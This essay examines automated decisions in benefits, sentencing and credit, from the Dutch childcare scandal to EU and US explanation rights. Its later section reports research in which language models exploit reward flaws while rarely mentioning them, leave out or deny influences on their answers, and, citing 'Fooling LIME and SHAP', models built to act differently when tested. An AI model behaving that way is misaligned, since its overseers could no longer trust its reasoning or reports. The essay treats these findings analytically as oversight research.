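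The courts could have stopped this, but the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, held for years that the law left the tax office no choice. In October 2019 it changed its position and ruled that the tax office could set the allowance in proportion to the costs a parent had paid, and had to consider how a demand for repayment would affect her. The court was interpreting the same legislation, so the statute had probably never required the tax office to grant either the full allowance or nothing. One critic quoted in DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) said the tax office had no legal duty to make someone repay €10,000 over an unexplained €10, and that judges had no duty to approve it.

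The fullest account of the affair is *Unprecedented injustice*, which a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives completed in December 2020. The committee found that the tax office had treated parents far too harshly for what it accused them of, and that the accusations were often wrong (NL Times, 2020). It held the prime minister, Mark Rutte, and three former members of the government partly responsible. Rutte's government resigned the next month. The court apologised in November 2021, and the head of its administrative law division said it had taken "a strict line for too long" (DutchNews.nl, *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims*, 2021).

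Korbee's *The Political Morality Surrounding the Dutch Child Benefits Scandal* puts the number of victims at about 26,000 parents between 2004 and 2019, while an opinion piece in The Brussels Times puts it at about 20,000 families. Some lost their homes, and some single mothers on welfare owed more than €50,000.

The government decided to write off the debts and start by paying every affected family €30,000, without looking at individual cases. This was quick, but it was another flat measure, so a parent who had repaid a few hundred euros got the same first payment as one who had lost her home. The newspaper NRC reported that 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to (NL Times, June 2026). The ministry did not explicitly deny this, but said it couldn't tell without reassessing every file. It had assumed its own records were incomplete and chosen to believe parents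 who said they had never received a letter, which risked paying the wrong people but was understandable after what the tax office had done.

### What the rule did and what the software did

People often describe the affair as an algorithm scandal. The tax office began using a risk-classification model in 2013. The model learned from earlier applications and scored each new one, and officials examined those with high scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

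Suppose 1,000 parents each have the €250 problem described above, and officials have time to check 100 of them. Whether a biased model, a fair model or a lottery picks the 100 affects who has to pay, but not the total officials demand. That total is €1 million under all or nothing and €25,000 under the proportionate rule.

The model was still unjust. If it sent officials to foreign parents more often, those parents faced more demands than Dutch parents with identical paperwork, and would have been right to complain even about €250. Under a harsh rule, a good model can also do more damage than a bad one. Software that found all 1,000 parents would raise the total to €10 million. A rule that seems tolerable when officials rarely catch anyone may become intolerable once software catches everyone, so an agency that automates its checks should review its penalties.

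### Uniform penalties and right ones

AI systems can also help set the penalty. Their main attraction is uniformity, since human judges' sentences vary a great deal. Ryberg, who defended sentencing programs against Taylor's objection about condemnation, mentions a four-year study in Nebraska in which one judge gave drug offenders prison terms twice as long as a colleague did in similar cases.

The legal theorist Vincent Chiao has proposed a remedy in which judges would record the relevant facts and the sentence in each case, and a program would learn from these records. In a new case, the program would predict the sentence that the judge's colleagues would typically impose. The judge could depart from the prediction but would have to explain her sentence. Chiao expects sentences to cluster more closely around the average.

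Ryberg accepts this forecast for the sake of argument but denies that the result would clearly be an improvement. Suppose three burglars have committed equally serious crimes and deserve three years each. Their judges would have given them four, six and eight years, but with the program all three get six. The first burglar serves two more years and the third serves two fewer. Either way, the three together serve nine years more than they deserve. Most theorists of proportionality think real sentences are too severe, so they can't assume that moving everyone towards the average is progress.

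Equal treatment may be worth something even when the sentences are too long, but Ryberg asks how much. If equality always came first, a court that had wrongly given one petty thief 20 years would have to give the next one 20 years. If the right level of severity always came first, even the slightest move towards it would justify any amount of inequality. The two values therefore have to be weighed against each other, and Ryberg says nobody has explained how.

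This objection is strong against the claim that uniformity is enough, but Chiao still has a modest defence. A burglar who gets eight years because of which judge he drew has a complaint that a burglar who gets six years like everybody else does not have. The eight-week stop is unfair even though it is perfectly uniform and no claimant can complain that another judge would have been kinder.

A program trained on real sentences reproduces their faults. It could learn from ideal sentences instead, but someone would have to work out the right sentence in thousands of cases, and no court would use the results if they were far below what the legislature had authorised. Ryberg calls this the dilemma of AI-based sentencing.

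The same problem affects tests of language models. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did and were closer to the judges' average than individual judges' sentences were. The paper treats that average as a minimal standard and argues that a model that does better on it is closer to any plausible right answer.

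A model that stays closer to the judges' average than the judges do doesn't necessarily sentence better. In the burglary example, the judges' average is six years, and their sentences differ from it by 1.3 years on average. A model that always gives seven years is only one year away, so it scores better on the test. But if burglars deserve three years, the model is always four years too harsh, while the judges are three years too harsh on average. The test does show that the models can be consistent. In *Punishment and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ryberg concludes that we largely lack the ethical theory to say whether a sentencing algorithm does the job better than a human judge.

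Chiao would compare the machine with current practice rather than with an ideal no court has reached. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* replies that you can't call a change an improvement without knowing the goal. That is true of small differences, but we don't need a complete theory to know that taking £760 for a £50 debt is worse than taking £20. An agency needs only judgments like that to remove many of its worst penalties.

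### Details that should not matter

Models are also less consistent than they appear. Their sentences can change when researchers alter details that have no legal relevance. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) made 177,100 versions of 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments by changing one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, or whether the trial was broadcast, and tested 16 models on them. At the setting that keeps random variation lowest, the sentence changed in more than 15% of cases on average. Some of this may still be random, but 14 of 15 models also showed more systematic bias than chance would explain.

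The biases tended to match those in real courts. Where sex made a difference, women generally got shorter sentences, and where household registration did, people from rural areas got longer ones. Models that predicted real sentences more accurately were also more biased, as Ryberg's dilemma would lead you to expect. None was very accurate. On average, their sentences were off by more than five years and by 219% of the real sentence. A sentence can't be more than 100% too short, so many must have been far too long.

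Hu and colleagues mostly tested small and medium-sized models without extended reasoning, so the size of the effect may not carry over to later models. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) includes GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.2 changed its decisions more often on 300 cases based on real COMPAS records than the study's 11 models did, as a group, on invented criminal cases. The comparison is uneven because it sets one model against a group, but real files contain more social clues than invented ones, so an agency should test its system on real files too.

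### Models as strict judges

Some details deserve attention even though no rule mentions them. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o responds to a sympathetic defendant. They repeated an experiment designed by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, in which 31 US federal judges had each decided an appeal in a war crimes case. The case had four versions, which varied in whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

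Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had behaved in much the same way, while the federal judges responded more to sympathy than to precedent. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the language model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, describes their attempts to make GPT-4o more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

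Posner and Saran think the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. They add that GPT-4o decided like a student, and we don't usually think students make better judges than professionals do. But experienced judges may be better than students at many things and still be too easily swayed by a likeable defendant. The experiment also used only 31 judges and four versions of a single case, so we can't conclude much from it about judges in general. Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quote a columnist's remark that the result shows either the fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom.

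Posner has since described a second experiment, about which country's or state's law applies to a dispute. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules correctly every time. Few people would want sympathy to sway a judge on a question like that.

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) examined how people and AI models decide cases in which a legal rule conflicts with justice. Their six experiments compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople, lawyers and judges, and covered about 50,000 decisions. People tended to balance law and justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. They were somewhat less rigid when asked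 to consider sympathy or to predict what a judge would do, but still far more rigid than people.

All three models have since been replaced by newer ones, and models behave differently in another role. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) used language models to simulate jurors with varied backgrounds. Defendants' emotional statements affected these jurors, sometimes for the worse. The jurors' early impressions were hard to change, and they favoured defendants they had something in common with.

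A model's strictness may therefore depend heavily on the role and instructions it receives. In the benefits case, a manager who replaced "apply the rules" with "reach a fair result" might alter thousands of penalties in an afternoon. The agency should treat new wording like this as a change of policy and test it on old files before using it.

### Whether mercy can be automated

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that a humane legal system depends on mercy, which nobody could automate, even in principle. They link mercy to role-reversibility, because a judge who could one day be in the defendant's position is more likely to show it. In a February 2026 lecture, Brennan-Marquez said more cautiously that mercy will be "far harder to automate", because justice gives people what they deserve, while mercy is undeserved and legal rules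 can't fully explain it (UConn School of Law, *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Much of what people call mercy isn't mercy in this sense. *Mercy*, a philosophical paper, describes how President Obama cut the sentence of a drug offender named Jones to the 16 years she had already served. He said the punishment hadn't fitted the crime. If he was right, she got a sentence closer to what she deserved, and a better sentencing law could have done the same for everyone in her position.

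An agency could tell its system to halve the penalty for anyone whose husband, wife or child died in the month before the mistake. A bereaved claimant who owed a £374 penalty would then pay £187. She would be entitled to the reduction, and if the system overlooked the death, she could complain that it had broken the rule. The reduction would therefore be a rule about mitigation rather than an act of mercy, which she could ask for but not demand.

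Removing the rule doesn't produce mercy either. If the system halved one penalty in 20 at random, some claimants would get a reduction that they didn't deserve and that no rule could explain. This wouldn't be mercy, because nobody would have spared them for reasons particular to them.

The hardest case for Henderson and Brennan-Marquez is a language model with open discretion, such as one an agency tells to reduce a penalty whenever the circumstances seem to call for it. Suppose the claimant writes that she forgot to report her wages in the week that the neighbour who brought her up was dying. No rule covers neighbours, but the model reads her letter and halves the penalty. It has responded to her particular circumstances without a rule telling it to, so the argument from rules no longer excludes mercy.

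They could answer that mercy also needs someone who has a right to exact the penalty and chooses to give it up, knowing what it is like to need the same kindness. On that view, the model's output resembles mercy, but nobody has been merciful unless we count the agency that gave the model discretion. This is a better argument than the one about rules, though it assumes that role-reversibility matters for its own sake, which Ebrahimi Afrouzi disputes. The argument also matters more in some cases than in others, since a murderer who asks for mercy may want another person to spare him, while the benefits claimant mostly needs the £187.

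She might even prefer a rule, because it would give her something to insist on. Sceptics about mercy would prefer one too, since they object that mercy treats people who did the same wrong differently. But nobody will write a rule for every neighbour, so some reductions have to be left to judgement.

### Consistency and the individual case

A claimant can't plan her life if her penalty depends on who reads her file, but a perfectly consistent system can keep making the same mistake about people like her. The agency could address both problems by letting the system use the graded scale to calculate the most a claimant can lose, and letting an official reduce that sum but never increase it. Claimants would know the maximum penalty, and an official could still lower it in a case like the dying neighbour's.

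Discretion of this kind tends to favour people who know how to ask. If officials reduced 15% of penalties for claimants who had an adviser and 3% for those who didn't, the agency would have reason to suspect that officials were rewarding well-written letters. It could then have the system check every file and point out any possible grounds for a reduction, whether or not the claimant had mentioned them.

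Sometimes the rule itself is the problem, and a decision-maker has no power to depart from it. Norton says that when the law compels a result she dislikes, she will "hold my nose and do it", but she may add a footnote explaining her objection and urging the higher court to reconsider. An AI system has no objections of its own, but the agency can program it to report every ruling in which the penalty is larger than the debt. Under the eight-week rule, every debt below £760 would trigger a report. After a few hundred reports, the managers should review the rule as well as the individual cases.

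## Giving reasons

The benefits agency could set a fair penalty without making clear to the claimant why she has to pay it. Suppose it writes that she owes £1,430 because its records of her income did not match what she declared. She would have to guess which payments the agency had counted, just as she would after a vague notice.

### What reasons are for

A reply that gives reasons can show the claimant that somebody considered her answer. If she wrote that three of the payments were train fares, the agency should say why it accepts or rejects that. If its letter only repeated the original finding, she would wonder whether anyone had read her answer.

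Reasons also let her challenge the ruling. In the Johannesburg school-fees case, the acting judge named an authority, so the father's lawyers could look it up and discover that it did not exist. If the judge had refused the father's request in a single line, they would have had nothing to check.

People also need reasons so that they can decide what to do next. An applicant who learns that a bank refused her because of her credit card debt can pay some of it off before she applies again. If the claimant knows that the agency counts any unexplained payment from an employer as wages, she can ask her employer to label the train fares.

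Finally, having to give reasons can make the decision-maker more careful. An official who has to write down why the £300 payments were wages may notice that she has no evidence for it. This helps even if the claimant never opens the letter. Filling in a template has no such benefit, because the program prints the same sentence whether or not anything supports it. Language models often answer better when they write out their steps first, so requiring reasons may improve their decisions too, but an agency would have to test this on its own cases.

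### Vredenburgh's case for a right to explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people have a moral right to explanations of important decisions that institutions make about them. She bases this right on people's interest in informed self-advocacy, which means knowing enough to look after their own interests. Before a decision, people need to know the rules so they can plan. Afterwards, they need to know how the institution applied the rules so they can spot mistakes and hold someone responsible. Neither purpose requires the institution to publish its computer code.

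Claimants should get reasons even if experts look after their interests, because they know facts about their own cases that the experts don't. An auditor could inspect the agency's system far more thoroughly than any claimant, but wouldn't know what the three £300 payments were for.

Another objection is that people who know the rules will exploit them, but how serious this is depends on the rule. A claimant who learns that she must declare her wages can benefit from knowing this only by declaring them, which is what the agency wants. But if the agency selects people for investigation partly because they often move money between accounts, someone who is hiding wages could stop moving money and become less likely to be investigated. An agency may therefore have good reason to keep secret how it chooses whom to investigate, but it has much less reason to withhold why it ruled against somebody.

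The hardest objection is that an opaque system might be more accurate. Suppose an opaque system gets 100 of 10,000 rulings wrong and an explainable one gets 150 wrong. If claimants can get 80 of those 150 errors corrected because they understand the rulings, 70 remain. If they can get only 20 of the opaque system's errors corrected, 80 remain, so the explainable system leaves slightly fewer errors. If the gap in accuracy were large enough, the opaque system would leave fewer, and Vredenburgh's defenders would have to say how many extra mistakes the right to an explanation is worth.

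Self-advocacy also doesn't explain why we should give reasons to someone who can do nothing with them, such as a prisoner with no appeal left. The dignitary account explains this case better, because telling a person why she lost treats her as someone who can understand the reasons.

### Three things called an explanation

People use "explanation" for at least three things: a justification (why the ruling is right), a causal account (what produced it), and a counterfactual (what would have changed it). The agency could write any of them to the claimant.

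| Kind of notice | What the agency might write |
|---|---|
| No real explanation | The income in our records did not match the income you declared. |
| Justification | You must repay 55% of any wages you did not declare. Your employer paid you £2,600. We counted three payments of £300 as wages because we have no evidence that they were for anything else. |
| Causal account | Our system classed every payment from your employer as wages if it arrived within three days of payday. All seven did. The system did not read the payment references. |
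| Counterfactual | If the three payments of £300 had been expenses, your debt would have been £935. |

Lawyers usually want a justification, because it connects the facts to the law and the claimant can dispute either. A complete description of the agency's software wouldn't make that connection. Danish law sets a sensible minimum for public bodies. Their reasons must cover the whole decision, relate to the circumstances of the case, and be true.

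The claimant can learn from the causal account in the table, but not from the justification, that the system never read the payment references. All three may have said "train fares". The justification's claim that the agency found no evidence suggests that somebody looked. Reasons are faithful when they actually produced the ruling. The justification's reasons did not, so they could mislead her about what happened even if they are good reasons in law.

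A counterfactual explanation, which tells a person what difference in the facts would have changed the ruling, is the easiest kind to act on. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommended counterfactuals for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), partly because an institution can provide them without revealing how its system works. But every ruling has many true counterfactuals. A claimant ordered to repay benefits might have owed nothing if she had never taken a job, but telling her so would explain nothing useful. A counterfactual also doesn't show that the rule is right, though it can expose a bad one. If she would have owed less with a different surname, she has strong grounds for complaint.

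For most rulings, the letter would probably need only a justification and a useful counterfactual, as long as anyone checking whether the letter is true can see the causal account.

### What European law requires

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, is the fullest judgment on explaining automated decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told CK her score and said it had given equal weight to certain facts about her social and demographic background. According to the referring Austrian court, the information she received showed very good credit, yet the operator had refused her based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

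The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The Court held that CK could require the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to obtain, and its main purpose is to let her give her view of the decision and contest it. A company must provide it even if its system is complicated.

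An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive the formula and the value the company gave her on each factor. He also wanted her to see a year of other people's scores so that she could check the calculation. The Court thought that neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that the Vienna court might find a counterfactual sufficient, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

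That is easier to read but harder to check. If the company had told CK that a higher income would have changed her score, she couldn't have verified it without the formula. The word "actually" therefore matters, because it rules out an explanation that merely sounds plausible. If the score sent to CK differed from the one used to refuse her, the company has to explain the difference.

The company had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union said that a company in this position must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person can see. Member states can't decide in advance that trade secrets normally override the person's right to see the information, as an Austrian law did. Giving the information to a court or authority lets someone other than the company compare the explanation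 with the system, though a court may again need an expert to do it.

The GDPR right has a large gap because it covers only decisions that a machine makes alone. If an official signs the agency's rulings, the agency may argue that it owes no explanation under this provision. Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly fills the gap. It applies when someone uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If she considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. The right covers systems listed in an annex to the Act, including many of those used for public benefits, credit, jobs and the courts.

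*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 doesn't quite say that, and "main elements" could mean less than the actual procedure and principles that CK can demand. It also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the right. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore expected it to remain secondary to the GDPR. Article 86 probably matters most when a person makes the decision with an AI system's help.

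The right in Article 86 of the EU AI Act appears to apply already, though its start date is hard to establish. Under *Article 113*, the Act in general has applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus delayed part of it. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the first three sections of Chapter III will now apply to the systems in the annex from 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places Article 86 outside that chapter, among the remedies in Chapter IX.

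But the right depends on a system being high-risk. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains, the delayed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Two readings seem arguable. A company could say that none of its systems will count as high-risk until December 2027. Someone who wanted an explanation now could reply that the annex already lists the systems, and that legislators would have named Article 86 in the Omnibus if they had meant to postpone it.

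The delay could be longer for older systems. For high-risk systems already in use before the delayed rules start, the Omnibus text applies the Act to operators only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency with an old system might therefore claim that it owes nobody an Article 86 explanation until then. But the GDPR right already applies when the agency rules without a human.

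### What an American lender must say

American credit law is more specific about what the letter must contain. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The statement "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". A lender may not say only that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or to reach a qualifying score. A notice about records that didn't match would probably fail this test too, although Regulation B doesn't cover benefits.

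Like the European judgment, the regulation's official commentary calls for faithful reasons, which must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, so lenders usually have to choose among the factors in a score.

The rule requires less than its wording suggests, because lenders needn't say how or why a factor counted against someone. According to the commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant can guess what that means, but she would have more trouble with a factor such as "type of shop used", since she couldn't tell which shops counted against her or what they had to do with repaying a loan.

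### Explaining a score after the fact

A lender that uses a simple scorecard can see exactly how many points each answer added. Many newer scoring models combine facts in ways that are harder to trace. Institutions often explain these models with attribution methods, which estimate how much each fact contributed to a particular score.

The LIME method makes many slightly altered copies of a person's file and records the model's score for each. It then fits a much simpler formula to those scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the real file. This formula shows which facts seem to matter for similar people.

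Another popular method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. Suppose the agency has a model that uses only two facts to estimate whether a payment is wages.

| What the model knows about the payment | Estimated chance that it is wages |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | 10% |
| It came from an employer | 40% |
| It arrived on payday | 20% |
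| Both facts | 90% |

Each fact's contribution depends on the order in which you add the facts. Learning that the payment came from an employer raises the estimate by 30 points if you learn it first, and by 70 if you already know about payday. The Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 50. For payday, the increases are 10 and 50, which average 30. The two Shapley values add up to 80, the difference between 10% and 90%.

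With 20 facts there are more than a million combinations, so the software normally tests a sample or uses a shortcut. A model usually can't leave a fact blank, so the software fills in values from other people's files. This can produce combinations that never occur in real life, such as a payday for someone who has never had a job.

Even an exact calculation can mislead, because the result depends on the comparison. The numbers above compare the claimant's payment with payments in general. If the agency compared it only with other payments from employers, the starting point would be 40%, the employer would contribute nothing, and payday would contribute 50 points. The main reason for the same ruling would change from the employer to the date. Under Regulation B's commentary, a lender may similarly compare an applicant with all applicants or with those who only just passed, and the two methods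 can produce different principal reasons.

An attribution also doesn't show whether changing a factor would have changed the decision. Suppose the agency treats a payment as wages whenever the estimate exceeds 50%. If the claimant had been paid on a different day, the estimate would have been 40%, and the agency would not have ruled against her. With a threshold of 35%, the ruling would have been the same on either day, even though the date's Shapley value would still be 30 points.

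An institution could also deceive people on purpose. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Both methods test a model on artificial files, so the researchers built models that discriminated by race on real data, including the COMPAS records, but switched to a harmless rule when the data looked artificial. The attributions could then point to the harmless factors.

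Few agencies would go that far, but an honest agency can still send misleading letters. Attributions help engineers work out where to look for a problem, but they are a poor basis for telling the claimant why she lost unless someone has also checked that changing the stated facts would change the ruling.

### Reasoning that a language model writes down

Language models can write their reasons in ordinary English, and many recent ones write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. But what they write can leave out some of the things that influenced the answer.

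A model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, and computes each one from everything it has received and written so far. Its written reasoning can therefore affect the answer, and in a long calculation it often must, because the model uses the text as working space. But the claimant's file also affects the answer directly. If a caseworker has noted that she seemed evasive, the note could lead the model to answer "wages" even if the reasoning discusses only bank statements. Developers mostly train models to produce correct answers, or answers that people like, and neither requires the written reasoning to list every influence.

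Researchers test for omissions by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. When the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin, Michael and colleagues, is an early study of whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always "A" in one test, and suggested an answer in another. Accuracy on 13 sets of reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias. In a separate test about social stereotypes, the models gave the same piece of weak evidence different weight depending on whom it counted against.

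Those models are now very old, and they wrote their reasoning only when prompted. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's formatting. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that included it, so an explanation is not safer to trust because it looks thorough.

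Training a model by rewarding correct answers made it mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. The researchers also trained models in six settings, each with a flaw that let them earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

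Without planted hints, the problem looks smaller. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini, but 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. The test detects only influences strong enough to produce a contradiction, so a low rate doesn't prove that a model's stated reasoning is complete.

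The kind of influence also matters. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind made the hints complicated enough that a model had to work through them in writing, and the written reasoning then revealed them much more reliably. This is encouraging for the arithmetic in the claimant's case but less so for prejudice, because a model needs several steps to work out 55% of £2,600 but none to be influenced by a foreign name or a rude letter.

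Asking a model what influenced its answer may not produce an accurate account. Walden's *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026) extended Anthropic's experiment by asking models directly about unusual content in the question. The models often denied relying on hints that had demonstrably changed their answers, even when the instructions allowed them to use hints.

*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (Yueh-Han et al., 2026) reports a more encouraging result. It tested whether models follow instructions about how to write, such as avoiding a certain word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in only 2.7% of its reasoning but in 61.9% of its final answers. A model that can't easily control its reasoning will also have trouble disguising it. But the claimant's letter is a final answer, which the model can shape much more easily. An agency should therefore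 keep the original reasoning as well as the letter, though some AI companies give their customers only a summary of the reasoning.

The laboratories themselves make modest claims. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading a model's reasoning is a promising way to notice bad behaviour but not enough to rule it out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, calls it a "new and fragile opportunity" and warns that future training methods could make the reasoning less informative. The use it discusses is also less demanding, since a monitor only looks for signs that a model is planning something harmful. A monitor that notices most bad plans could be very useful, but the claimant needs the reasons given in her own case to be true.

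### Whether judges do any better

A defender of AI systems can reply that judges rationalise too, and the evidence supports this. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked.

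Lawyers have taken a test much like the planted-hint test. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack gave German legal professionals a shoplifting case and had them roll a pair of dice loaded to total either three or nine. The participants then considered whether the sentence should be more or fewer months than the dice showed. Those who rolled nine gave an average sentence of about eight months, compared with about five for those who rolled three. A judge influenced in this way would probably not mention the dice in her written reasons.

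If a ruling were legitimate only when its stated reasons were faithful to how the decision was made, many human rulings would fail. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to machines only because their reasons can be incomplete. But it doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant, since we would also want to know if a human judge had decided a case by rolling dice.

A judge's stated reasons can be worth having even when they leave something out. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is usually more general than the decision it supports, so anyone who gives one must treat other cases the same way or explain the difference. Suppose an official tells a claimant that any unexplained payment from an employer counts as wages. When the next claimant receives a £50 wedding present from her employer, the official has to call it wages, ask for an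 explanation, or admit that her rule was too broad. Both claimants can hold her to the reason she gave, whatever her actual reasons were.

On appeal, a higher court can't see into the judge's mind, but it can check whether her reasons are legally sound and whether the evidence supports them. If the reasons are bad, it can overturn her decision. She knows this when she writes them, and she may change her mind if she finds that she can't defend her first impression.

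An AI system's reasons can be examined in the same way, but by themselves they don't bind it in later cases. A language model could rule that unexplained payments count as wages, then rule the opposite an hour later with an equally fluent explanation. It has no record of the earlier ruling unless the agency provides one.

### Making a machine's reasons bind

The agency could supply the missing commitment by publishing the grounds its system may rule on and building the system so that it can't use any others. The language model would read the claimant's file and fill in a short form for each payment. The form would record the date, the amount, whether the payment was wages, expenses or unclear, and the document that supports the answer. An ordinary program would then apply the published rules to the forms and calculate the debt. The program would have no information about the claimant's name,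 her postcode or the tone of her letters.

The program's design would then ensure that the reasons given for the calculation were the actual ones. If the form for each £300 payment was marked "expenses", the debt would have to be £935. If a claimant with the same forms owed more, anyone could see that the program had not followed its rules.

The design doesn't show why the model wrote "wages" on the form. An angry letter might still have influenced the answer. The agency could give officials only the form and the document it cites, and ask them whether the document supports the answer. Suppose officials check 200 forms and agree with 190. In the other ten, the stated ground doesn't support the finding, so the agency should withdraw those findings regardless of the model's reasoning. For the 190, the officials have shown that the stated grounds were good enough, but not that the model relied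 on them.

A sufficient reason may be most of what an individual claimant needs, but a system can give one to every person and still treat a group unfairly. Suppose 1,000 claimants with English names and 1,000 with foreign names have all lost their receipts. The system accepts the word of 700 of the first group and 400 of the second. Each of the 900 people it rules against gets a letter saying, correctly, that she had no receipt. Nobody could tell from a single letter that the names influenced the decisions. To find that influence, the agency has to compare outcomes across cases and change the names in test files.

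Software updates can also break a commitment. Suppose the system accepts "travel" in a payment reference as evidence of expenses, then stops accepting it after an update. The agency has changed its rule without telling anyone, perhaps without knowing it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that American agencies keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. An agency would have to go through a new legal process before making an update that amounts to amending the rule the system applies. This would help claimants rely on reasons given to other people, although somebody would have to decide which of many small updates matter.

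Some cases won't fit a fixed list of grounds, such as the one in which the employer pays the sister's wages into the claimant's account. The form therefore needs an "other" box, and a case with that box ticked should go to an official. The official can then give a reason that isn't on the list, and the agency can decide whether to add it to the list for everyone.

### Keeping opaque models out

Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, would go further and limit fully automated decisions to models that people can interpret, such as a decision tree whose every step an official can follow. He argues that attribution methods only approximate what a complex model does, and become less reliable as its complexity grows. A person who receives an inaccurate explanation may be unable to contest an unfair decision, or may wrongly trust it.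 More powerful models could still help human decision-makers, for example by showing them how colleagues had decided similar cases.

Douglas accepts that complex models tend to be more accurate, so his proposal would sacrifice some accuracy. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that complex models have this advantage. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a simple model can often do about as well as a complex one when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table. Her best-known example is a short list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It uses only age, sex and number of previous offences, and was about as accurate as COMPAS on records from Florida.

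This is a strong argument against using secret scores for loans, benefits or sentences. If a simple model does just as well, the institution loses nothing by using it, except perhaps a product it could sell. The argument is weaker for claimants' letters and receipts. A decision tree can't read a letter, so an agency that banned all opaque models would have to pay officials to read everything or stop accepting letters. For small debts, it seems a reasonable compromise to have a language model enter the facts from these documents in a form and a simple program apply the rules, provided that an official takes over when the claimant disputes what the form says.

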